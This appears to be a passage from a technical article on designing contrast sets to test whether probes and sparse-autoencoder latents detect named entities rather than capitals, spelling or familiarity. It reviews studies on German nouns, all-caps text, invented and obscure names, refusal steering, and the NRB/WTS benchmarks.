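German capitalizes every noun, so ordinary German text provides a control that English has only in headlines. Many German surnames are also common nouns, which allows closely matched pairs:

- **Entity:** "Sie sah Herrn Koch" ("She saw Mr. Koch")
- **Not an entity:** "Sie sah den Koch" ("She saw the cook")

"Koch" has the same spelling, capital and position in both sentences, and neither looks odd. German verbs and most adjectives are lowercase, so a detector of capitals would do well at separating names from all other words. The comparison therefore has to be between names and common nouns.

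Early language software had to handle this difference. *Adaptive Sentence Boundary Disambiguation* describes a program that finds the ends of sentences. If a capitalized word isn't in its dictionary, the program gives it a 0.9 probability of being a proper noun. The paper notes that this rule would have to change for German.

Because capitals don't separate names from other nouns in German, Thielen built a name-finder that relied on other clues. It looked for titles such as "Herr" and "Dr.", and for place-name endings such as "-hausen". It also used grammar, since the name in "die Strategie Frankreichs" ("the strategy of France") has no article before it, whereas the noun in "die Strategie des Mörders" ("the strategy of the murderer") needs one. In a test on 25,000 words of newspaper text, these simple rules found about 65% of roughly 1,300 name words, missing 461, and wrongly marked only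 30 other words as names. Much stronger systems exist now.

The same clues can mislead a tester. If all the names follow "Herr" and all the common nouns follow an article, a detector that only picks up articles would pass the test. The test set should include names that take an article, such as "die Türkei" ("Turkey"), and common nouns without one, such as "Wasser" in "Sie trinkt Wasser" ("She drinks water").

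If a detector found in English also separates German names from other German nouns, capitals can't explain its success in German, where all nouns are capitalized. The detector might still use capitals in English, because a model can combine several clues and rely on whichever is available. A claim about English therefore still needs the English controls.

#### Scripts without letter case

If a detector separates names from common words in Hebrew, Arabic or Chinese, it can't be using capitals.

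Failure, such as ToMMeR's low recall in Chinese, is much harder to interpret because languages differ in more than capitals. Mueller and colleagues found that a multilingual version of BERT scored 1.00 in English, 0.70 in Hebrew and 0.65 in Russian on the simplest sentences, where the verb comes right after its subject. Russian has capitals and Hebrew doesn't, so missing capitals can't explain both low scores. Mueller and colleagues think the likely cause is that the model's vocabulary and training text were mostly in the Latin alphabet.

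Testing a detector on both Russian and Hebrew helps separate the effect of capitals from that of an unfamiliar script. If the detector works in English but fails in both other languages, unfamiliar scripts or limited training are plausible reasons. If it fails only in Hebrew, the lack of capitals becomes a more likely explanation. Russian and Hebrew also differ in many other ways, so it would be better to compare several languages with capitals and several without. Lowercasing the Russian text is a more direct test of whether the detector relies on capitals.

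Scripts without capitals can have other visual clues to names. Japanese writers usually put foreign names in katakana, a set of characters they also use for borrowed words such as "tēburu" ("table"). A katakana detector could therefore be mistaken for a detector of foreign names, just as a detector of capitals can be mistaken for a name detector in English. Borrowed common words can serve as a control because they are written in katakana but aren't names.

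### Text in all capitals

In "SHE FLEW TO PARIS" and "SHE FLEW TO SAFETY", the name and the common noun are both in capitals. A detector that responds only to capitals would have an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs, and so would one that responds only to capitals that stand out from lowercase text. A detector that separates the two must be using the words or their context. In pairs such as "A WALK WITH MARK" and "A NASTY BURN MARK", the word is also the same, so a detector can separate them only by context.

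In title case, "Paris" is capitalized and "in" is not, but all-caps text removes this difference. All-caps text is also less natural, and a detector that fails on it might still work well on ordinary text.

#### Acronyms

In ordinary text, a word in full capitals is often an acronym, and many acronyms name organizations. An organization detector might therefore fire on "SAFETY" because it looks like an acronym. That would explain why the older NLTK tagger labeled everything it found in capitals as an organization.

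Not every acronym names an entity. "NATO" names a particular organization, while "GDP" is a measure that every country has. Comparing "a report on NATO" with "a report on GDP" in ordinary text shows whether a detector responds to acronyms in general. If it does, its response to text in all capitals will be hard to interpret.

All-caps text also makes some common words identical to acronyms. "WHO APPROVED THE VACCINE" could be a question or a statement about the World Health Organization. As with lowercase "apple", the original label may no longer fit, so the tester should put context that settles the meaning before the word or leave the word out.

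#### Unusual token splits

Dillitzer and colleagues found that putting whole inputs in capitals increased the number of tokens in Qwen2.5 7B by 7.7%, while title case increased it by 1.9% and lowercase barely changed it. The increase varies by word and by model. "RUNNING" is one token in Gemma 2, two in Llama 3 ("RUN" and "NING") and three in Mistral, while "running" is one token in all three models.

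As with lowercased text, the tester should match names and common words by their number of tokens and, where possible, by their last token. The surname "MANNING" would pair well with "RUNNING" in any model whose tokenizer ends both with the token "NING".

#### How capitals change a model's attention

The study by Dillitzer and colleagues provides the most detailed recent evidence on how models process capitals. The researchers changed only the letter case of the input and measured attention to the target, which is the text of the correct answer.

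The study used 15 capitalization patterns. Three put the whole input in capitals, lowercase or title case. The other twelve combined four styles for the target (capitals, title case, lowercase and alternating case, as in "tArGeT") with three treatments of the surrounding text. The study covered the nine text models and four models that also process images.

For the text models, the researchers added up the attention to all of the target's tokens in the final layer. They left out special tokens and the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, and rescaled the rest to total 100%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the target received about 4% of the attention with ordinary spelling, averaged over three tests. Changing the letter case had these effects:

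| Letter case | Change in attention to the target, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Target in capitals, the rest as written | +2.06 |
| Target in capitals, the rest lowercase | +2.05 |
| Target in capitals, the rest alternating | +1.59 |
| Target alternating, the rest as written | +2.77 |
| Whole input in capitals | +1.16 |
| Whole input in title case | under +0.4 |
| Whole input in lowercase | under +0.4 |

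Putting only the target in capitals increased its share of attention by about half, and putting the whole input in capitals increased it by more than a quarter. The first increase could be a response to emphasis, since the target stands out, but the target doesn't stand out when everything is in capitals.

Most of that increase came from the reading test SQuAD v2, where attention rose by 2.63 points, compared with less than 1 point on each of the two multiple-choice tests. Putting only the answer in capitals raised attention on SQuAD v2 by about the same amount (2.7 points), so contrast with the surrounding text made little difference there.

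Token splits may explain part of this. The measure adds up attention over the target's tokens, so an answer that splits into more pieces than the words around it could gain a larger share. Dillitzer and colleagues argue that splits aren't the cause of the effect in general. In short sentences whose tokenization stayed stable, capitals on the target still increased attention by 0.54 points. This supports an effect of capitals themselves, but the increase is only about a quarter of the 2.06 points in the main tests, so splits could account for some of the difference. On XQuAD, another reading test, putting everything in capitals had almost no effect, between −0.06 and +0.06 points in English, German, Spanish and Russian.

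Attention changed very little in the two reasoning models. With the target in capitals, the largest increase was 0.16 points in Qwen3 4B Thinking and 0.05 points in gpt-oss-20B. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning filters out the effect of letter case. This is doubtful because they measured attention while the models were processing the input, before any reasoning had begun. These models also started with less than 1% of their attention on the target, so even a large proportional increase would be a fraction of a point. On ARC-Challenge, the share in Qwen3 4B Thinking rose from 0.6% to 0.9% with the target in capitals and the rest lowercase, which is proportionally about as large as the rise from 6.1% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5 7B.

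#### A separate baseline for capitals

Attention shows how much a model draws on a word, not whether a neuron responds to it as a name, so the study can't show how any entity detector responds to capitals. It does show that models process text in capitals differently from ordinary text. Dillitzer and colleagues also compared activations in layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B with and without capitals on the target, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that the activations pointed in the same direction. Changed token splits may account for some of this difference too, but a probe trained on ordinary text could easily give unusual values for words in capitals.

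The models can evidently still answer questions about all-caps text. Putting the text in all caps changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by no more than half a point on the multiple-choice tests and raised its F1 on SQuAD v2 by about 2 points. Among the seven models that answer directly, the largest drop was 6 points, for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, on ARC-Challenge. As with lowercase names, the tester should check that the model still recognizes the entity before attributing a miss to the detector.

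Names in capitals need to be compared with common words in capitals. Suppose a detector has these average values:

| | Name ("Paris") | Common noun ("safety") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| All capitals | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The correct comparison, between "PARIS" and "SAFETY", gives a difference of only 2. Comparing "PARIS" with the ordinary "safety" gives 6, which wrongly suggests that two-thirds of the entity effect remains. If the values had been 4 for "PARIS" and −5 for "SAFETY", the detector would have separated them as well as it did in ordinary text, although a threshold chosen on ordinary text might have missed the name.

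## Invented names

An invented name such as "Norlandia" has entity status when a sentence uses it as a name, but no model has learned anything about the country. It therefore separates entity status from familiarity, which occur together in "She flew to Paris":

| What the detector responds to | "She flew to Paris" | "She flew to Norlandia" | "She flew to safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity status | yes | yes | no |
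| Familiar entities | yes | no | no |
| Unfamiliar entities | no | yes | no |
| Name-like strings | yes | yes | no |

These phrases can't separate entity status from name-likeness. That takes a name such as "Biscuit".

Confusing familiarity with entity status can lead to two opposite mistakes. A researcher might label a neuron an entity detector because it responds to famous cities, presidents and companies but not to common nouns. If it only detects familiar entities, anyone who uses it to remove customers' names from chat logs will miss almost all of them, because the model has never learned about most customers. A researcher might also reject a good detector of entity mentions. Such a detector responds equally to "Paris" and "Norlandia", so someone who tested it only on real and invented names would see no difference and might conclude that it detects nothing.

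Invented names can also mislead a researcher who does want to measure familiarity. If the invented names look odd, a detector that responds only to odd-looking strings will separate them from famous names.

### Known-entity and unknown-entity latents

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on familiarity in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They searched Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for sparse autoencoder latents that distinguish entities a model knows from those it doesn't, and later repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B.

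They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had each model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. The unknown entities are therefore real, since they also come from Wikidata, and an entity can be known to one model and unknown to another.

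Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess some facts correctly. Such guesses can also make the labels depend on spelling. One of the facts is a city's country, which a model can often infer from the city's name. If the model correctly guesses the country of a city with a typically German name, that city can't count as unknown. The unknown cities may therefore include an unusually large share of names that give no clue to their country.

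The researchers calculated a separation score for each latent, which is the share of known entities it fires on minus the share of unknown entities it fires on. A latent that fires on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. A classifier that uses only whether this latent fires would have an AUROC of 0.9.

To find general latents, they calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers and leveled off around layer 9 of 26. The top two latents, one for known and one for unknown entities, worked across all four types:

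| The known-entity latent fires on | The unknown-entity latent fires on |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |

Names in both columns have capitals, so letter case can't explain the difference between them. Name-likeness might explain some of it, since "Joordan" is a misspelling that probably splits into different tokens from "Jordan". "Turquoise Submarine" is much harder to explain this way, because it consists of ordinary words and ends in the same word as the real title. "Wilson Brown" is also hard to explain this way, because it is made of two common names. But these are selected examples, and the main dataset doesn't match known and unknown entities for spelling.

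Either latent might still need a capital in order to fire at all, which lowercase versions of the names would show.

#### Songs released after training

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These titles are real, so nobody had to invent them, but the models are unlikely to have learned about the songs:

| Model | Titles that activate the unknown-entity latent | Titles that activate the known-entity latent |
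|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The unknown-entity latent fires more often than the known-entity latent in every model, as it should. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activate neither latent, so even together the two would detect mentions poorly.

#### Predictable words

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation, on ordinary web text, between the latents' activations and the probability the model had given each token. The largest correlation was 0.067, for the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. This is evidence against the explanation that the known-entity latent responds to predictable words, such as "Submarine" after "Yellow" in the title of the Beatles' song.

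A correlation of 0.067 can still reflect a large difference in predictability, because the latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any correlation small. If the latent were simply on or off, this correlation would mean that the tokens it fires on were almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. The same calculation gives almost no difference for the known-entity latent in Llama or the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. Predictability may therefore explain part of what the known-entity latents do in Gemma, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole.

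#### Steering refusals

Ferrando and colleagues also changed the models' behavior by adding a latent's direction to the activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's question. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer almost every time, while removing that direction from its weights made refusals much rarer.

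Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer when the direction was added. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals in Llama.

These experiments show that the directions can affect whether a model answers. Whether the latents respond to familiarity or to spelling is a separate question.

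### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Obscure real names can help separate familiarity from spelling. A model has little information about either an obscure athlete or an invented one, so a detector that responds only to familiarity should respond about equally to both, even though a researcher made up one of the names.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran this test on four Polish-language Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka chose 42 famous names and 42 obscure ones, and invented 42 more in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each name appeared in a short Polish question, such as "Who is Roman Lewandowicz? Answer in one sentence." The main results use the activations at the question's last token, before the model begins its answer.

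Brzezinka measured dispersion, or how widely the activity in a layer is spread over its neurons. The idea was that recalling a known entity might involve fewer neurons. The calculation squares each neuron's activation *a*<sub>i</sub> and divides it by the total, which gives that neuron's share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the activity. It then combines the shares in two ways:

- **Inverse participation ratio:** the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub>². It is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity, and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally.
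- **Entropy:** −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>. It is 0 for a single neuron and about 6.9 for 1,000 equal ones.

Because a few neurons have extreme values in any text, Brzezinka first capped the highest 1% of activations. The results for athletes, using whichever layer and measure separated the groups best, were as follows:

| Model | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented | Token count alone, obscure vs. invented |
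|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0.515 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.741 | 0.515 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.638 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.971 | 0.806 | 0.638 |

Measured by AUROC, dispersion separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly without any invented names, which is strong evidence that it responds to familiarity. But a model has often seen a famous surname such as "Lewandowski", so dispersion could be responding partly to the surname rather than the person. Keeping the surname and changing the first name would test for this, just as "Turquoise Submarine" keeps the last word of "Yellow Submarine".

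#### What the difference between obscure and invented names means

A pure familiarity detector would normally score about 0.5 at separating obscure from invented names, but choosing the best of many layers raises the expected score by picking up chance differences. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of famous and invented athletes and repeated the selection, the average score was about 0.65, and one shuffle in twenty scored above roughly 0.70. The obscure and invented groups are the same size, so a similar threshold should apply.

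By that standard, the smallest model's 0.699 could easily be chance, and the 0.741 is only slightly above chance. The scores of 0.824 and 0.806 are unlikely to be chance. Probes trained on the same comparison reached 0.819 to 0.913, so all four models' activations probably contain some information that separates obscure from invented names.

Part of the difference may come from length. Token count alone separates the groups a little in the two larger models, where dispersion also scores higher. The letters of the invented names may also be unusual in ways that length doesn't capture. Or part of the difference may be familiarity, if the models learned a little about some of the obscure athletes. Brzezinka treats the 0.70 to 0.82 range as an upper limit on how much spelling and plausibility contribute to the dispersion results. The probes might depend on spelling more than dispersion does.

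#### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Under strict grading, the smallest Bielik model didn't give a fully correct answer about any of the 42 famous athletes, yet dispersion separated them from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.946. The model had evidently learned something that set the famous names apart. Ferrando and colleagues used labels that depend on correct facts, so some of these athletes might count as unknown under those labels. A tester should therefore specify whether "familiar" means that an entity is well known or that the model can recall facts about it.

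Every question in the study contained a name, so it did not test mention detection. Dispersion might look the same for a question about a common noun as for one about an obscure athlete.

### How much the spelling gives away

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a larger study by Brzezinka, measured the spelling shortcut directly. It used 1,200 real Polish entities, divided into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones with similar token counts. A classifier given only short sequences of letters separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. Length or token count alone reached at most 0.61, so matching token counts left most of the spelling difference in place.

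Brzezinka compared this baseline with activations from the largest model in each of four families:

| | Bielik 11B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, real vs. invented | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.903 |
| Dispersion, real vs. invented | 0.746 | 0.657 | 0.666 | 0.707 |
| Letter sequences, real vs. invented | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Correlation between familiarity score and page views | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

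Dispersion scored below the spelling baseline in all four models. On these names, it provides no evidence that the models recognize real entities by anything other than their spelling.

The probes beat the baseline by 0.07 to 0.15. Brzezinka concludes that spelling doesn't explain their scores, while granting that they may be partly based on it. But spelling could support a higher score than the letter classifier's 0.786, because that classifier had at most 1,440 names to learn from, whereas a language model has been trained on vast numbers of names and may be much better at recognizing whether one looks real.

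Page views help distinguish familiarity from spelling. The correlations with page views come from a similar probe and cover only real names, so they don't depend on how Brzezinka invented the others. In Bielik 11B, popular entities had clearly higher familiarity scores, as expected if the probe tracks familiarity. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the probe separated real names from invented ones, but its scores hardly varied with popularity.

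Qwen3 14B also answered only 16% of questions correctly for the most popular tenth of the entities. Its probe may respond largely to how natural the names look. Alternatively, the model may recognize names it has seen without having learned much about the entities.

Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation with popularity from 0.10 in the model that PLLuM 12B is based on to 0.28 in PLLuM 12B, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in a second pair of models. Because the names were the same before and after, the increase probably reflects what the models learned about the entities.

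Brzezinka also steered refusals in Gemma 4 12B, using the difference between the model's average activations for famous athletes and its average for obscure and invented athletes combined. Moving the activations away from "famous" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and moving them toward "famous" lowered refusals about the others from 73% to zero. Random directions of the same size garbled the output. Because the comparison group includes invented names, the direction may partly reflect spelling as well as familiarity.

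### Real names that sound invented

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, show how easy it can be to separate real from invented things when the invented names are obvious. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as Norlandia, Karvistan and the element-like "Pyrithanium", in 50 questions, and about real things in 50 similar ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

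A perfect score is less impressive when the answer can often be predicted from the names themselves. The overall size of the entity token's input activations, before any processing by the model, classified 83% of the items correctly. A single neuron in layer 15 classified 88% correctly.

Galeone and colleagues argue that the model does more than react to odd names, citing one of its attention heads, which separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. This is a useful control, like the obscure athletes in the Bielik study. But a model has seen the tokens of common names more often, so the same comparison also needs a baseline that uses only the input activations.

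Names such as "Vanuatu" would provide a better test. Vanuatu is a real country, but its name could pass for an invented one. Together with ordinary-sounding names, it allows a tester to cross familiarity with how natural a name looks:

| | Looks like an ordinary country name | Looks invented |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the country | "Portugal" | "Vanuatu" |
| Country doesn't exist | "Norlandia" | "Tsngawnol" |

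A familiarity detector separates the rows, and a detector of natural-looking names separates the columns. The tester must first check that the model knows something about Vanuatu.

Galeone and colleagues included ten questions about real things with invented-sounding names, but only to test whether steering damaged the model's answers. The model got 60% of them right both with and without steering. Before steering, it got 100% right on easy questions and on questions about obscure things with ordinary names. They don't report the probe's scores on the invented-sounding names, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would mistake Vanuatu for an invented country.

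#### A latent that detects without steering

One latent in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Galeone and colleagues multiplied its activation by up to 50, but the model didn't refuse more often. Ferrando and colleagues had obtained nearly 100% refusals in the same model with their unknown-entity latent. Differences in method might explain this. Ferrando and colleagues chose a latent for how well it worked across entity types and added its direction directly. Layer 22 is also close to the end of the 26-layer model and may be too late to affect whether the model refuses.

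Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting an unknown entity and refusing to answer depend on different directions. The cosine between their detection and refusal directions was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. Combining the two increased refusals more than the effect of the detection direction alone would suggest. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". "Unknown-entity latent" is therefore an incomplete description, since two latents that fit it can have very different effects.

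#### Looking for facts instead of a score

Another way to avoid the spelling problem is to look for facts in the activations. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translates differences between activations into words from the model's vocabulary. In the small model Phi-2, Nikola Tesla's name produced words related to alternating current, and Marie Curie's produced words related to radioactivity. Invented names produced only fragments of themselves. A natural-looking spelling can't supply a fact about alternating current, so this is better evidence of familiarity than a high probe score. The method works only for entities whose facts the tester knows to look for.

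### How to make invented names

Invented names should differ from real ones only in being unfamiliar to the model. For people, the simplest method is to combine a real first name with a real surname, as in "Wilson Brown". This keeps the spelling natural and lets the tester choose parts about as common as those in the real names. Both parts should suggest the same origin, because an unusual mixture could itself be a clue that the name is invented.

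Place names often have only one word, so the tester has to build new ones from letters. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used a program that learns how often each letter follows another in existing names and generates new names with similar letter pairs. It produced "Norminsk", which looks like a real city, but also "Jamoates", which is less convincing as a country. When the source names came from fiction, including words from invented languages, the results included "Tsngawnol". Matching letter pairs is therefore not enough, and the source names should be of the same type and origin as the real names in the test.

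A tester can check the result by training a letter-sequence classifier like Brzezinka's on some of the names and testing it on others. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the invented names need revision. Token counts should also match in every model under test. The Bielik study couldn't fully match them for cities because a few major city names are single tokens and no invented name is. Leaving those cities out would solve the problem.

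#### Checking for real bearers

Invented names often already belong to a real person or thing. Dies and colleagues checked theirs against databases, had a model look for known entities, and searched the web. Even so, their invented drug "Alumil" shares its name with a Greek aluminum company, and "Norlandia" is also a Norwegian company that runs nurseries and care homes.

A search can't rule out every real person with an invented name, and it usually doesn't need to. There must be real people called Wilson Brown, but the name still works if the model hasn't learned about any of them. A widely known company with the same name is a bigger problem.

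The tester shouldn't remove invented names just because the model classifies them as real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) started with 156 entities, some real, some fictional and some newly invented, and dropped those that Llama 3.3 70B misclassified. Four of the five it dropped were invented names. This filtering may have suited the paper's purpose, but in a contrast set it would remove the most convincing invented names and make the test easier.

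Famous fictional names can't replace invented ones, because they appear in models' training data. Dies and colleagues treat places such as Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, as familiar. On average, the models gave higher probabilities to the words in statements about fictional things than to those in statements about newly invented ones.

#### Adding obscure real names

Every set of invented names should come with obscure real ones of the same type, origin and length. If a detector treats the two alike and responds differently to famous names, invention can't explain the difference. There are several ways to find suitable names:

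- **Rare names in a text collection.** *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched a large collection for exact matches with thousands of candidate names and kept rarely mentioned people. This works best when the tester has the model's actual training text.
- **Rarely viewed Wikipedia pages.** Brzezinka's larger study used these, although page views are only a rough guide to what a model has read.
- **Names that appeared after training.** The newly released songs are an example. They need replacing whenever the tester moves to a newer model.

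Names that a language model makes up while answering are less suitable for these contrast sets. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), models listed academic papers' authors, and a probe at the end of each name separated correct authors from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.82. Both groups of names came from the same model, so their style should be similar. But a wrong author can still be a famous researcher, so the probe's labels reflect both whether the answer is correct and whether the name is familiar.

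The same applies to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which trains probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes. The training labels come from web searches, and the probes sometimes flag other false details too. This helps catch errors, but it doesn't test whether a word names an entity.

### Invented common nouns

A detector that fires on "Norlandia" might be responding to any new word. Invented common nouns test for this. Psychologists often use "dax" as a made-up word in studies of how children learn language, and it can be a name or a common noun depending on the context:

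| | Capital | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Her Brother Dax | her brother dax |
| Common noun | Her Broken Dax | her broken dax |

The invented word is the same in every cell, so its novelty can't explain a difference between the rows. An entity detector should respond more strongly when the word refers to the brother than when it refers to the broken object, whether or not the word is capitalized, while a detector of new words should respond in all four cells.

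This test would be particularly useful for the unknown-entity latent that Ferrando and colleagues found. In an appendix, they show its activations on sentences with invented terms, including an alloy called "Quixium" and a plant called "Glibberthorn". All of these terms are capitalized, so the examples can't show whether the latent would also fire on "a glibberthorn". If it did, "unfamiliar word" would be a better label than "unknown entity".

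Like "Mark" at the start of a sentence, "Dax" in "Dax arrived" needs an earlier sentence to settle its meaning, as in "Her brother was late. Dax arrived at nine."

An invented common noun can also be mistaken for a name if it lacks an article. Dies and colleagues included "Dostab is a scencer" in a set of invented word definitions, where "dostab" was supposed to be a common noun, but the sentence looks more like a statement about the job of a person named Dostab. "A dostab is a kind of scencer" would remove the ambiguity.

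"Dax" isn't ideal for testing language models. It is a first name, a town in France and, in capitals, the main German stock index, so it appears as a name in many models' training data. It also appears in published research as a made-up noun. Many new words from a letter generator would be better, with each word appearing in all four cells.

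## Common nouns used as names, and names with more than one type

Many real words are both names and common nouns. "Rose" is a person in "my neighbor Rose" and a flower in "a red rose". "Target" is a retailer in "shares of Target" and a goal in "the sales target". As with "mark" and "biscuit", a detector can separate the two uses only by context. Unlike an invented word such as "dax", a real word has a usual role, and a detector may respond to that role regardless of context.

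### Building pairs from the same word

A small set might look like this, with title case supplying the capitals:

| Word | Name, capital | Name, lowercase | Common noun, capital | Common noun, lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | My Neighbor Rose (disputed) | my neighbor rose (disputed) | A Red Rose | a red rose |
| Target | Shares of Target | shares of target (disputed) | The Sales Target | the sales target |
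| Hope | Her Sister Hope | her sister hope | Her Last Hope | her last hope |
| Chase | Money From Chase (type disputed) | money from chase (type disputed) | A Car Chase | a car chase |

Readers could reasonably dispute the marked items. "My neighbor rose" can mean that the neighbor stood up, and title case doesn't help because it would capitalize the verb too. "A neighbor named rose" avoids this ambiguity. "Shares of target" could be the start of "shares of target companies", so "a cashier at target" is safer. Chase could be a bank or a person, but it names an entity either way, so the tester can keep the phrase for testing entity status but not entity type.

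Some nouns refer to a particular thing without naming it, as "the museum" does in a story about one museum. Under the labeling instructions used by Ewais and colleagues, "museum" counts only as part of a proper name. A contrast set needs a similar rule, or annotators may disagree about phrases such as "the target".

Phrases like these expose a detector of words that are sometimes names, which would respond equally to "her sister hope" and "her last hope".

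*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses a similar design to evaluate latents. It takes pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" meaning the universe and "space" meaning a gap. The word is always a single token in GPT-2 small, so differences in tokenization can't explain the results. One of its measures is how often the meanings match when the word activates the same latent in both sentences.

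Applying this method to "rose" would show whether the latents distinguish the person from the flower. But if two sentences activate different latents, the difference might reflect topics, such as neighbors and gardens, rather than whether the word is a name. A latent for entity status would have to separate names from common nouns across many words.

#### A small test of language models' answers

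Latifi (2025), in *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?*, tested six systems on a short passage with names such as "Justice Hope" and "River Clark". Three were language models and three were traditional language tools. The F1 scores for finding people were as follows:

| System | F1 for people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 |
| Stanza | 0.87 |
| NLTK | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 |
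| spaCy | 0.47 |

The passage has only 119 tokens, 13 of which belong to people's names. A system that scored 0.96 missed one of the 13 and had no false positives. spaCy found four. Latifi describes the study as a pilot and treats the differences as a rough guide.

Despite the title, the passage never uses "hope" to mean the idea, and all the names in it are capitalized. The test therefore shows that some systems can recognize unusual names, but not that they can tell the two uses of a word apart. NLTK does well here, even though its tagger behaved much like a capital-letter detector when tested on aviation records. Some labels are also disputable. Latifi counts "Justice" as part of a person's name, but "Justice Hope" could be a judge whose surname is Hope.

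### From entity status to entity type: NRB and WTS

A word can also name several types of entity. "Obama" usually refers to a person, but it is also the name of a city in Japan. Both uses have entity status and are capitalized, so a detector can't use either property to tell them apart. A person detector could depend on the type the string has most often in ordinary text or on its type in context.

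*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) introduces a pair of test sets to separate these explanations. The paper uses "name regularity bias" to mean relying on clues in a name while ignoring evidence from its context. The main test set, NRB, contains 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which the clues in the name conflict with the context.

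#### How the sentences were chosen

The team started with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. The page for "Bromwich", for example, leads to a city, a football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich. A database of facts gave the entity type of each article, and the team assumed that the name had that type throughout the article. They then ran two taggers, which are programs that label names by type:

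- **An ordinary tagger.** Stanford's name-finder saw the whole sentence, including the name. The team kept a sentence only if this tagger gave the wrong type with a confidence above 0.85.
- **A context-only tagger.** This program replaced the name with an empty slot and estimated which type best fit the surrounding words. It had to choose the right type, with a probability at least 0.25 higher than that of the next one.

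The context-only tagger is a simple model trained on five-word sequences from Wikipedia, with names replaced by their types. In "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", it gave the position of "Obama" a probability of 0.61 for location, 0.28 for organization and 0.11 for person. In a sentence about Kenny Bromwich's first match, the ordinary tagger labeled "Bromwich" an organization with 97% confidence, while the context-only tagger correctly gave person the highest probability.

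A human checker then removed the 1.3% of sentences with wrong labels or too little context. In the remaining sentences, the surrounding words indicate the type, but the name led at least one tagger to the wrong type.

The companion set, WTS (short for "witness"), has 5,192 sentences with the same names. Both taggers were right on these sentences, but the context-only tagger's top two types were less than 0.1 apart. The sentences are easy because the name's usual type is correct, not because the context is clear. For "Obama", WTS has a sentence about the president.

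A tagger that looked only at names and ignored their context would do well on WTS and badly on NRB. Both sets come from Wikipedia and contain the same names, so unfamiliar words or a general difficulty with Wikipedia text would lower both scores. A large gap between them therefore suggests that the tagger relies on each name's usual type.

#### What the taggers scored

Ghaddar and colleagues trained five taggers on the English CoNLL-2003 news text and measured F1:

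| Tagger | CoNLL test text | NRB | WTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

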